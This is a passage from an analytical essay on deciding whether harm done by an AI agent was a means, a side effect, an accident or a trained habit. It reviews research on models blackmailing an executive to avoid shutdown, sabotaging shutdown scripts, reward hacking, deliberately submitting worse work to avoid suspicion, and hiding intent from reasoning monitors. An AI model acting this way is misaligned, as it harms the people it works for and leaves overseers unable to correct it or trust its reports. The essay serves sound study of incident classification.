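If the sceptic's sentence is true, people who hold any of the first three views could accept it too. It also contains most of what an investigator needs to call the stoppage a means, so the investigator can use that label in a report without settling what a mind is. The practical problem is getting evidence that the sentence is true.

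### The actions alone

In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) ask when researchers can confidently label an AI system strategically deceptive. They define strategic deception as systematically trying to cause a false belief in order to accomplish some outcome. The false belief is therefore a means, and labelling it raises the same difficulties as labelling any other harm an agent may have used as a means.

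Some researchers adapt a scale from research on animals. A stick insect misleads predators by its shape. A dog that whines at the door as if it needs the toilet, then plays in the garden, may only have learned that whining opens the door. A poker player bluffs because of what the bluff will make an opponent believe. To find out whether the dog is more like the poker player, one can watch what it does when its owner is clearly sceptical. If it whines just as before, it is probably repeating a learned response.

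AI systems can be equally hard to classify. In one experiment that Smith and colleagues discuss, training rewarded a model for favouring loan applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised explicit mentions of nationality in the model's summaries. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants in more critical language, which got past the monitor. It may have planned to fool the monitor, or it may just have acquired a reflex for writing critically about some people. Smith and colleagues guess that it was a reflex, because the training task was so narrow, but they think it would take further investigation to be sure.

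An incomplete record can make an action look worse than it was. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 model received a prompt which said that a correct answer to a biology question would help the user build a biological weapon, and which instructed it to reply with a single letter. The model often gave a wrong letter, then added that it had done so deliberately to disrupt the user's plan. Someone who saw only the letter might conclude that the model was trying to deceive the user, but a model with that aim would be very unlikely to disclose that its answer was deliberately wrong.

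A single stop command is consistent with either a plan or a habit. Bratman's marks of intention help to tell the two apart, because a fixed habit poorly explains why an agent works around obstacles.

*Lessons from a Chimp*, written by scientists at the UK's AI Security Institute and elsewhere, warns researchers studying AI scheming against relying on striking behaviour. It compares their work to research in the 1970s that seemed to show apes using sign language. When the psychologist Herbert Terrace reviewed recordings of a chimpanzee called Nim, he found that many of Nim's signs imitated what the trainers had just signed. The paper argues that scheming researchers have repeated some of the same errors, including trusting anecdotes too much and using too few control conditions.

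An incident report has to explain a single event, and one well-documented case is worth recording because it is enough to prove that an agent can do something. But one case doesn't justify calling the harm a means. That label implies that the agent would have acted differently in other circumstances, which we can only show by comparing its behaviour across them.

### Written reasoning

A chain of thought can show what an agent knew before it acted. *Is Gemini 3 Scheming in the Wild?* describes an agent, built from an official Google tutorial, that received an unexpected response from one of its tools. In its reasoning, the agent recognised an explicit rule and saw that it could comply by refusing the request. It then broke the rule and reasoned about concealing this from the user. Such a record lets an investigator rule out ignorance of the rule.

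Smith and colleagues think that, for the models they studied, a clear written statement of an intention to deceive is usually enough to label the behaviour as deceptive. Those models were much less capable when they couldn't write out their thoughts, and the most sophisticated deception researchers had found depended on written reasoning. An agent that has to work out a long plan will therefore probably write some of it down. But deleting a folder takes so little planning that an agent may do it without writing down why.

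What the agent doesn't write is much weaker evidence. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) gave a small reasoning model multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that a professor favoured a particular wrong answer. They selected 40 questions where the hint made that answer at least ten percentage points more likely. For each, they found a chain of thought that reached the professor's answer without mentioning the professor.

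They then removed the hint from the prompt, pasted in the opening of that chain of thought and had the model finish it 100 times. The longer the opening, the more often the model gave the professor's answer, and the increase was usually gradual. The hint had influenced many small steps, such as which fact to recall and whether to reconsider. Across all the reasoning they collected, the word "Wait", which often introduces a second thought, appeared 30% less often when there was a hint. An agent short of disk space could similarly convince itself that a folder's ownership label is out of date, without ever writing that it needs the space.

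Training can make written reasoning even less informative. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analyses a small training run, separate from its production models, in which the training process had access to the model's reasoning and so directly shaped it. Cheng (2026) quotes the results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. During training, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features associated with hacking became 26% more common in the solutions. The share of reward hacks that went unmentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

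In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before. This suggests that training on the reasoning made the model stop mentioning hacks in the other run.

The rise to 36.4% is in the share of hacks that went unmentioned, so it doesn't mean that hacking itself tripled. But it does mean that an investigator can conclude less from finding no mention of a hack. Suppose a suspicious solution has an even chance of being a hack, and honest solutions never mention hacking. If 11.2% of hacks go unmentioned, finding no mention reduces the probability of a hack from 50% to about 10%. If 36.4% go unmentioned, it only reduces it to about 27%.

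Training on the reasoning isn't the only thing that can make it misleading. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports that a model trained with a KL penalty, which discourages it from drifting too far from its earlier version, learned to hack while its chain of thought described solving the problem. This is worse for an investigator than a log with no plan in it, because the log contains an innocent plan that the model didn't follow.

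Models also differ in how well they can control what they write in their reasoning. Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro has more control than any other current model, and that nobody knew this when the model was released because there was no benchmark for it yet. Anyone who relies on a chain of thought in an incident report should therefore state how the developer trained the model's reasoning and whether anyone has tested the model's control over it.

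### Answers to later questions

Investigators can also ask an agent why it did something, but the model can usually read the log and write a plausible explanation from it, much as an outsider would. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59. It described the method taught in schools, adding the ones and carrying the 1. The researchers found from its internal activity that one pathway had instead estimated the size of the answer while another worked out the last digit.

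Questioning a model can still help distinguish deception from role-play. In one test that Smith and colleagues examined, the prompt tells the model it is a secret agent guarding classified documents, gives it a reason to hide a security breach, and has the President ask whether everything is safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied that everything was, and included stage directions about its rigid posture and the adrenaline in its veins. When Smith and colleagues asked it who would probably write prompts like those in the test, it often guessed an AI safety researcher, which it seldom did for prompts from real users. It nearly always went back to describing itself as Gemini when told to stop role-playing.

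The result was different when the researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company. They found it very hard to make Gemini drop this claim, although strong evidence sometimes worked. They think the prompt may have changed what the model believed about itself, in which case it wasn't lying. An agent that has read a false statement about who owns a folder could likewise believe it.

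Asking a model whether a scenario is realistic may itself prompt doubt, so the answer doesn't prove that the model doubted the scenario when it acted. A model that is keeping up a lie may also lie to the investigator. Even a confession needs checking, because language models tend to agree with what a questioner suggests.

### Blackmail with one fact changed

Researchers can test an explanation of an agent's behavior without relying on the agent's own account by changing a fact and rerunning the task. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), by Aengus Lynch and colleagues, did this with 16 models from several developers. In the best-known scenario, an agent that handles a company's email learns that an executive plans to shut it down that afternoon and that he is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each resorted to blackmail in 96% of runs.

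The threat was a means in those runs, because the plan worked only if Kyle feared exposure enough to cancel the shutdown. Revealing the affair was part of the plan only if the threat failed, and doing so too early would have wasted the agent's leverage. The models weren't simply blackmailing anyone whose secrets they found, since they almost never misbehaved when the researchers removed both the planned shutdown and the conflict between the agent's goal and the company's.

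In another version, the researchers told Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test before it acted. It blackmailed Kyle in 55.1% of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it wrote that it was being tested. This counts against the idea that the model blackmailed people because it thought it was playing a part in a test. But the researchers didn't control which belief the model had. Whatever led it to call the situation real could also have made it more willing to blackmail, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of the belief alone.

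The models' reasoning often mentioned their own survival, which made self-preservation look like the motive. Macar and colleagues tested this on four models with published weights. For each model, they collected 20 chains of thought that ended in blackmail. They cut each one off before a given sentence and had the model continue from there 100 times. If a similar sentence appeared later, they removed it too and repeated the process until no similar sentence appeared.

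Sentences about survival, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", disappeared after one to four rounds. Removing them barely changed how often the model chose blackmail or each of the alternatives, such as a polite appeal. Sentences in which the model formed its plan had a larger effect. Macar and colleagues conclude that the statements about survival are more like after-the-fact rationalisations than causes.

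The experiment shows that those sentences themselves had little effect. The prompt still contained the planned shutdown, and the model could respond to it without writing about survival. The finding about plans matters more for classification because it links the blackmail to steps in which the agent worked out how to use the affair.

Macar and colleagues also found that the effect of adding sentences to a model's reasoning depends on where the sentences come from. They inserted sentences expressing doubt or ethical concern into the chain of thought. Sentences they wrote by hand or took from other contexts had little effect on the rate of blackmail. Sentences the model itself had generated at that point in its reasoning had much larger effects and sometimes eliminated blackmail. An investigator who types a warning into a log, reruns the agent and sees no change could therefore wrongly conclude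 that the agent doesn't respond to warnings.

### Shutdown with clearer instructions

Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. OpenAI's o3 often sabotaged the shutdown mechanism, sometimes even after being told to allow the shutdown. Many readers took this as a sign of a survival drive.

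Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes a similar experiment, mainly with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers counted the model as compliant only if it asked for the next problem immediately, so even looking around first counted as noncompliance. They changed the instructions or the timing and ran each version 1,000 times.

| Version | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
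| No advance warning about the shutdown | 7% |
| Advance warning, with an instruction to comply | 84% |
| Shutdown explicitly takes priority over the maths | 100% |
| Same priority, and the model will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Shutdown comes after the model has submitted its answers | 100% |

The 7% is less alarming than it looks, because in many of the other runs the model only tried to submit answers early or save work. In the version with a warning, though, it tried to disable or rename the shutdown script in some runs. Whenever it failed to comply in that version, it mentioned finishing the task or keeping its progress in its reasoning.

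The last row is close to the guarantee test described earlier. Once the model had submitted its answers, shutdown no longer threatened the task and the model stopped resisting, as one would expect if it had resisted in order to finish the maths. An agent that valued survival for its own sake would still have had a reason to resist, especially when it faced being wiped. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in the last three versions, with 500 runs each.

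The evidence has limits. Zero failures in 1,000 runs is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. The version that gave shutdown priority also included an instruction to keep requesting the next problem, because the model had sometimes done nothing, treating inaction as the way to accept a shutdown. The rise from 84% to 100% therefore can't be attributed to the clearer priority alone. In a follow-up by Palisade, clearer instructions reduced resistance without eliminating it. Google DeepMind tried Palisade's wording in its own environment and found it less effective than DeepMind's wording.

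The post concludes that the behaviour is better evidence of accident risk, where neither the user nor the model intends harm, than of a model pursuing its own agenda. A critic commented that the instructions had only outweighed the model's reasoning. In the critic's view, the model could still have recognised that avoiding shutdown helps with its task, as it would with many other goals, which is the kind of reasoning that worries people about more capable systems. A defender of the post answered that, to produce these results, the model needed to recognise only that a particular shutdown would interrupt a particular task. He thought a general drive for self-preservation was possible but saw no evidence of one in this experiment.

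Both sides accept that the model may have resisted because shutdown would interrupt the maths. If so, it disabled the script as a means to finishing the task, and this was not an accident even if the instructions were unclear and the model had no wish to survive. However, in 89% of the failures in the version with a warning, the model wondered whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge. A model that concluded that the user wanted it to get round the shutdown still disabled the script on purpose, but it made a mistake of fact about its instructions and didn't knowingly defy anyone.

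### Measurements of internal activity

A *probe* is a small program that learns to predict something about a model, such as whether it is being deceptive, from the model's internal activity. In 2025, Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research tested probes on Llama 3.3 70B. The best probes caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive responses when set to wrongly flag 1% of ordinary conversations.

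Smith and colleagues argue that such figures depend on labels that may be wrong. One of the tests used an insider-trading scenario in which the model plays a trading bot called Alpha, acts on an illegal tip and hides it from its boss. If the model is only playing a part, a probe that detects "deception" there may have learned to detect fiction. A detector trained on learned reflexes may also fail on planned deception, because the two may have little in common inside the model. Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann found a simpler failure in 2024. Probes trained to detect which statements a model believed failed on negated versions of the same kind of sentence.

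Defenders of this research can reply that a detector doesn't have to read intentions perfectly to be a useful alarm, and Smith and colleagues agree that one with any signal at all could help. But investigators writing an incident report have to explain what they found, and an alarm only helps them decide where to look. If a probe detected that the model was representing the loss of another team's work, they still wouldn't know whether the model's plan depended on that loss.

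To show that, researchers would have to change the internal activity and see what the agent does. If they suppress the activity that represents the machines coming free, and the agent no longer sends the stop command but otherwise works normally, a realist would regard this as good evidence of intention. This test requires access to the model's internals and confidence that the researchers suppressed the right thing. At present, investigators can more often change the task than the model.

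### Grading the evidence

The scale below is a proposal based on these experiments, not a published standard. It grades evidence of the role a harm played in the agent's plan, using the stopped job as an example.

| Grade | Evidence required | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | A single action, or only the agent's later explanation | The log shows one stop command, and the agent later says it needed the machines |
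| Moderate | Reasoning from before the act, supported by several actions | The agent writes that stopping the job will free machines, then sends the command again when the job restarts |
| Strong | Repeated runs in which changing one fact has the effect that the explanation predicts, while a control change has no effect | The agent leaves the job alone when other machines are free, but still stops it after an unrelated notice of the same length |

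The unrelated notice is a control, since any new message might make an agent more cautious. A probe result could support any of these grades but shouldn't raise one by itself until researchers have better examples to test probes on. Evidence that the agent expected the harm needs a separate grade.

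## What each label predicts about the agent

After establishing what happened, the operator of the midnight job still needs to predict what the agent will do tomorrow night and choose a repair that will stop the harm from recurring. Knowing what part the harm played in the agent's plan should help with both.

### Predictions and repairs

If the operator of the stopped job removes the stop command, the agent will still be short of machines. Bratman's marks of intention imply that it will look for another way to free some, such as filling the shared disk until the other job crashes, and will check whether it worked. A more capable agent should find more ways to do this and use them more skilfully.

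The agent in the delayed job has no reason to keep the other team late. If it gives the other team's time some weight, it should switch to a method that is just as fast and delays nobody when one appears. A completely indifferent agent has no reason to prefer either method and may go on choosing the harmful one. A more capable agent may see more harmless options, but it may also put a heavier load on shared machines.

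The agent that deleted the wrong folder was trying to delete only its own files, so it should make fewer such errors as its information and reliability improve. The total number of accidents may still rise if operators respond by giving the agent longer tasks and wider permissions.

The repairs in the table follow from these predictions and are a proposal, not a published scheme.

| Part the harm played | Repair that should work | Repair that should fail |
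|---|---|---|
| Means (stopped job) | Remove the need, with more machines or a later deadline | Remove the stop command and leave the shortage |
| Foreseen side effect (delayed job) | Offer an equally fast method that delays nobody, and tell the agent to prefer it | Tell the agent that the other team will be late, which it already knows |
| Accident (deleted files) | Put the owner's name on the folder and ask for confirmation | Tell the agent not to delete other teams' files, which it believes it is obeying |

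A reckless agent needs two fixes. If it deleted a folder despite estimating a one in three chance that the folder belonged to someone else, labeling folders with their owners' names would remove that uncertainty. But the agent also acted while unsure, and it may do so again wherever a label is missing unless the operator requires it to stop and ask.

### Cheating as a means

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) collects cases in which models worked around the checks on a task. METR, which evaluates AI models, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol put exploits into its intermediate submissions to learn about hidden tests. Anthropic documented a case in which a model got unauthorised access to the correct answers, then deliberately handed in a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". The "means"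 label predicts this kind of adjustment to protect a plan's result. But these are single cases that people recorded because they were striking.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports a larger test, with 17 experiments and 20,111 agents. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct solution could pass. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test, or report the fault. The only means of passing was to cheat by writing code to fit the faulty test, which the instructions forbade.

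In the first experiment, 7% of agents working alone cheated. When the instructions included a sentence stating that code passing the visible tests is accepted, 30 of 68 agents cheated, compared with 4 of 68 without it. In another experiment, 14% cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail, compared with none of those that saw an empty record. If agents cheat in order to pass, they should cheat more when passing counts for more and when they have seen honest work fail, as they did here.

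The cheating also spread. Agents in a team could read a record of one another's code, and 94% of those who saw a teammate's accepted cheat cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. An agent that cheats only to get its code accepted should not cheat after seeing that a teammate's cheat was rejected. This prediction was less accurate, because when an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 59 of the 172 agents who saw them still cheated.

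Vaid offers two explanations for the copying. The record may supply a *method*, code that passes a test honest code always fails. Or an accepted cheat may act as *permission*, in which case the agent has made something like a mistake of fact about the rules, and correcting it should reduce copying. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. Vaid considers such experiments the better evidence for permission, but an "accepted" label also shows an agent that the cheat works, so the experiments don't cleanly separate the two explanations.

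Warnings separate them better, because a teammate who names the faulty test and repeats the rule gives agents information without changing which code gets accepted. With one cheater on the team, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. In another experiment, though, 82% still cheated after a warning if the record marked the cheat as accepted, compared with 20% if the cheat had no label. Warnings therefore prevent much of the cheating, but far less of it once agents can see that cheating works.

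Cheating carried over to new work in some conditions. Given a second problem with an empty record, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen nothing. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figure was 39%. The models' weights never changed, so most of the tendency must have been in the conversation. Starting a new conversation is therefore an easy fix.

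Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated, and no code was labelled "accepted". Three rounds after cheating first spread, the share of cheaters had risen from 11% to 30%, but only to 12% where honest agents posted warnings. On the second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Whether cheating carries over to another problem may depend on agents seeing a cheat accepted, but the networks also differed from the teams in other ways.

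Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Other models cheated when they had the same need and opportunity, so a prediction based on the label applies to a particular model.

### Systematic and incoherent error

Accidents should become rarer as agents become more reliable, but reliability doesn't necessarily improve on long tasks. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ask whether models fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by acting in ways that serve no goal. They ran each task many times, usually at least 30, and split the error into two parts:

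- error = bias² + variance
- error-incoherence = variance / error

Bias measures how far the average result is from the right one, and variance measures how much the results differ between runs. Error-incoherence is 0 if a model makes the same mistake every time and 1 if its mistakes have no consistent direction.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 models on exam questions, coding tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more incoherent their errors became. Harder questions take longer, which could have explained the pattern, so Hägele and colleagues also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were again more incoherent, though about equally accurate. This doesn't prove that length causes incoherence, since an attempt may run long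 because it has already gone wrong.

On easy questions, the errors of larger Qwen3 models were more consistent than those of smaller ones. On the hardest questions, incoherence stayed level or rose with model size, though the trend was noisy.

The two kinds of error also need different fixes. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several of o4-mini's answers to a question, variance fell in proportion to the number of answers, while bias stayed the same. An agent can't average out a deletion after it happens, but an operator could have several copies of the agent vote on a command before one of them runs it. Voting won't help if every copy makes the same mistake.

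Whether an agent's errors are mostly bias or mostly variance does not show whether the harm was intended or accidental. Suppose an agent does some harm with probability *p*, and the right result is never to do it. With squared error, which the paper uses for coding tasks, the error is *p*, the squared bias is *p*² and the variance is *p*(1 − *p*). Error-incoherence, the variance divided by the error, is therefore 1 − *p*. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs in the main scenario, which gives an error-incoherence of 0.04. In the runs where it wrote that it was being tested, it did so 6.5% of the time, which gives 0.935. But the threat is a means to the agent's goal however often the agent makes it. An agent that makes the same wrong deletion in every run because it trusts an out-of-date ownership label has an error-incoherence of 0, although each deletion is an accident.

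Hägele and colleagues expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. But their tasks had clear targets, and they worry that systematic error would come to dominate as models improve if the training objective were badly specified. The models they tested are also well behind current ones. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes more recent misbehaviour as "still somewhat incoherent" but increasingly like that of a system trying to score well. Hägele and colleagues' results are a good reason to expect accidents on long tasks, but they don't show that planned harm will become less common.

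### Harm selected by training

The agent that stops other teams' jobs at the start of every task, even when machines are free, does not clearly fit the label "intended", "foreseen" or "accidental". Training rewarded the habit because stopping jobs freed machines then, but freeing machines is not part of any plan the agent has in tonight's task.

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe how such habits spread, using an equation from evolutionary biology. Let *s* be the amount of a trait in one of the model's outputs, *T* its average over all outputs, and *ω* the factor by which a training step changes an output's probability. For a trait that can be read from the output itself:

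- change in *T* = Cov(*ω*, *s*)

where Cov is the covariance, which is positive when the two quantities tend to rise together. Suppose the agent stops another job in 20% of its training runs. A training step multiplies the probability of those runs by 1.2 and of the others by 0.95. The covariance is 0.20 × 1.2 − 0.20 = 0.04, so the agent will now stop a job in 24% of runs.

The equation gives the same answer whether stopping jobs earned the reward or merely accompanied whatever did. In a simulation by Soubki and colleagues, training increased a trait that had no effect on reward but was more common among good actions. They also trained a small language model on arithmetic questions that came with a suggested answer, rewarding only correct answers. If the suggestions had been right at least half the time in training, the trained model followed almost every wrong one. The researchers call this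 hitchhiking too, because the reward didn't target agreement. But following suggestions would often have earned a reward, so this case is closer than the simulation to the agent's habit of stopping jobs.

Højmark and colleagues test whether a model is *trying* to earn reward, which neither case shows. They change what the model believes about its grader, the automated process that scores its answers. They took checkpoints (saved versions) of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training and made two copies of each. One copy learned from thousands of invented documents that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Each copy then faced a task that it could finish only by breaking a promise to be honest.

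| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint's choice depended heavily on what it thought the grader wanted. Breaking the promise therefore looks like a means to a good score, even in runs where the model doesn't write this down. A model that acted out of habit would break the promise about equally often whatever it thought the grader wanted. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to replicate the effect on the open model Olmo 3 and didn't find it.

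Researchers are also trying to work out when training produces reward-seeking rather than habits. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, sets out a method for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to argue that more varied training favours reasoning about reward, presumably because a single habit rarely earns reward in every environment.

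A habit that training selected doesn't behave as either "accident" or "means" predicts. It could be called an accident because the agent doesn't aim at the harm and may not expect it, yet better information won't fix it, since the agent sends the stop command even after learning that machines are free. It could also be called a means because training reinforced it for what it achieved, but if the habit is fixed and the operator disables the command, the agent has no reason to look for another route.

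If *training* continues with the command disabled, the prediction changes, because any other behaviour that frees machines will now earn reward and training may reinforce that instead. Vaid recounts a similar result from a 2025 experiment by Baker and colleagues. When they made a monitor of the model's reasoning part of the training reward, agents under strong optimisation kept hacking but stopped revealing the intent in their reasoning. A selected harm can therefore be rigid within one task and yet adapt to obstacles over many rounds of training. No other label predicts both, which is the reason for proposing a separate class. The proposed class covers only habits that no plan in the task explains, since it would otherwise include almost everything a trained model does.

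The repair should be to change what training rewards. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) supports this. It predicts whether training under different reward functions will amplify or suppress a misbehaviour, based on how common the misbehaviour was before reinforcement learning and how much reward it earned compared with the alternatives. Removing bad examples from the training data is less dependable. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026) traced a tendency to blackmail largely to the "teacher" model that had written the example answers. For some small sets of prompts, having a different teacher write the answers removed the tendency, but deleting the prompts did not.

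Changing the reward may also fail if the model is seeking reward rather than following a habit. Højmark and colleagues warn that training might only update such a model's beliefs about what graders want in a particular setting. The model would then behave well where it expects a grader to apply the new standard, but could behave as before elsewhere.

### Whether only frequency and severity matter

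A safety engineer might object that the labels distract from what matters, which is how often an agent does harm and how bad the harm is. If three agents each cause another team to lose eight hours on one night in twenty, the expected loss is 0.4 hours a night for each agent, whatever it planned.

A measured frequency of harm is a reliable predictor only while the setting stays the same. Vaid's agents cheated 7% of the time alone and 94% of the time after seeing an accepted cheat, and the late o3 checkpoint's rate of broken promises ranged from 9% to 87% depending on one belief. Evaluators should measure frequencies in more settings, but they can't test every setting, and the label helps them choose. They should test a harm used as a means when the need is greater or no honest route is available, and test an accidental harm by giving the agent misleading information. Unlike a frequency alone,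 the label also suggests which repair to try first.

An average also doesn't show whether failures happen together. Suppose a thousand copies of an agent together lose an average of one folder a night. If the errors are independent, the operator will rarely lose more than a few folders at once. But the average would be the same if a shortage of disk space led every copy to delete a folder on one night in a thousand, and no folders were lost on the other nights. A false label that misleads every copy could have the same result, so the risk of losing many folders at once depends on whether the error is systematic, not on whether the harm was a means.

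Operators should still use frequency and severity to decide what to fix first. If an operator's agents stop one job a year deliberately and delete somebody's folder every night, and each incident does about the same damage, the operator should start with the deletions.

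## Categories for incident reports and alignment assessments

An operator can distinguish a deliberate stoppage from a mistaken deletion only if somebody recorded what the agent was doing at the time. Few published schemes for AI incidents collect this information. Some have a field for intent, but it usually refers to a person's intent rather than the agent's.

### Published fields for intent

The MIT AI Risk Repository is a database of 1,725 risks drawn from 74 earlier frameworks. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) classifies each risk by timing, by the entity that causes it (human, AI or other) and by intent. A risk is intentional if it is "an expected outcome from pursuing a goal" and unintentional if it is unexpected. "Other" covers risks whose source framework leaves the intent unclear. Expecting the outcome is enough, so the delayed job counts as intentional,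 like the stopped job.

Slattery and colleagues' taxonomy doesn't always make clear whose expectation matters. If the entity is an AI system, one would naturally assume that the system expected the outcome. But one of their examples of an intentional risk is an AI system that somebody programmed to deceive, and there the intention is the programmer's. *Astra* (2026), which reuses the taxonomy, illustrates intentional harm with state-sponsored disinformation. Slattery and colleagues labelled 35% of the risks intentional, 35% unintentional and 30% other. A single reviewer coded each risk, and the team has not tested whether outside users would choose the same labels.

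The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University wrote two sets of fields for the AI Incident Database, a public archive that relies mainly on news reports. In the first, *CSETv0*, annotators recorded a "probable level of intent". They chose "deliberate or expected" if the system behaved roughly as at least one of the people responsible for it expected, and "accident" if the harm came from unexpected behaviour. They classified 72 incidents as accidents, 4 as deliberate or expected, and 24 as unclear.

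The later version, the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1_Annotator-3*, has a narrower question: "Was the AI intentionally developed or deployed to perform the harm?" The answer is no for all three versions of the midnight job, because nobody built or deployed the agent to hurt another team. According to the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts*, two annotators classified each incident independently before a peer review. The charts don't give a rate of agreement. CSET applied its taxonomy to nearly 300 incidents between June 2022 and June 2024, then stopped.

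*The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) also uses "intentional" to refer to human intentions. Harm is intentional if a developer designed the system to cause it, a user misused the system or an attacker interfered with the system. Unintentional harm includes AI failures, failures of human oversight and "integration harm", in which a working system causes harm because of where someone has deployed it. For example, Starbucks used scheduling software that cut costs as planned but left staff with unpredictable shifts and pay. Hoffmann calls this unintentional because the company probably didn't adopt the software to cause hardship. If managers expected the hardship, it was a foreseen side effect of *their* plan.

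Hoffmann acknowledges that dividing harm into intentional and unintentional hides negligence and recklessness, and suggests that future work could divide intent more finely. Outsiders seldom see how a company made its decisions, so Hoffmann treats borderline cases as unintentional unless there is evidence otherwise. This is a reasonable presumption about people, but the total for unintentional harm then includes some cases in which the intent is unknown.

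### A catalogue based on the AI system's own goals

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, looked for evidence of what AI systems themselves were pursuing. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) collected posts from the social network X that included screenshots of, or links to, conversations with AI systems. They searched for scheming, which they define as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, and for related behaviour that was only covert or only misaligned. A first automated screening left 183,420 posts, which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored from 0 to 9.

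Posts counted as incidents only if they scored at least 5, which required clear evidence and a scheming-related explanation more plausible than "mundane explanations". After removing duplicates, Shaffer Shane and colleagues had 698 incidents from October 2025 to March 2026, of which 516 scored 5, 152 scored 6, 29 scored 7 and one scored 8. In the incident that scored 8, an agent submitted code to a widely used software library and, when a volunteer maintainer rejected it, published a blog post shaming him. Shaffer Shane and colleagues interpret the blog post as an attempt to get the code accepted, which would make the shaming a means to that goal.

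The score combines several things that an incident report should separate. A post can score 5 because the evidence is partial, the behaviour is minor or the source is doubtful. The instructions told the model to "default to mundane error" when in doubt, yet the catalogue includes an apparent accident in which a Google coding tool misunderstood a request to clear a cache and wiped a user's entire drive. Shaffer Shane and colleagues accept that the more serious harms they found are hard to attribute to strategic scheming, and that weak capabilities could explain several of them.

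They also measured agreement between raters. Two human experts who scored 52 posts had a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.70, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.77 against the experts' consensus.

These figures are encouraging, but they don't establish that people can agree on what counts as an incident. Quadratic weighting penalises a disagreement by the square of its size, so scoring a post 4 instead of 5 is penalised only 1/81 as much as scoring it 0 instead of 9. Yet the line between 4 and 5 determines which posts enter the catalogue, and almost three-quarters of the incidents are just above it. High agreement was also easier to reach because the 52 posts included both examples of scheming-related behaviour and posts that the researchers had judged to show none.

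The table applies these schemes to the midnight job. The entries are inferences from the definitions.

| Scheme | Whose intention | Stopped job | Delayed job | Deleted files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slattery and colleagues | Whoever causes the risk | Intentional | Intentional | Unintentional |
| CSET, first version | People responsible for the system | Accident | Accident, unless they expected the delay | Accident |
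| CSET, later version | Designers and deployers | No | No | No |
| Hoffmann | Developer, user or attacker | Unintentional | Unintentional | Unintentional |
| Shaffer Shane and colleagues | The AI system | Scheming-related, if it broke the rules for sharing machines | Unclear | Mundane error |

### Reporting rules that leave intent out

The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) tells the database's editors to include harm whether it is accidental, negligent or malicious, and usually to omit their own "interpretation of intent". This is sensible for people who work from news reports and rarely see an agent's log.

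Another of their rules could exclude useful evidence. They count a near miss only if something independent of the AI system prevented the harm, and exclude cases where a built-in safeguard prevented it. Suppose the agent in the stopped job sends its command and a permission check refuses it. If editors regard the check as part of the system, they won't record the attempt, although it is as much evidence of the agent's plan as a successful command would be.

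*Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (OECD, 2024) defines an AI incident by its consequences, as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm. The OECD's common reporting framework has 29 criteria, narrowed from 88 candidates, and seven of them are mandatory. The mandatory criteria include a description of the incident, the type of harm, its severity and the AI system's connection to the harm. None of these four requires a statement about intent, though a reporter could include one in the description.

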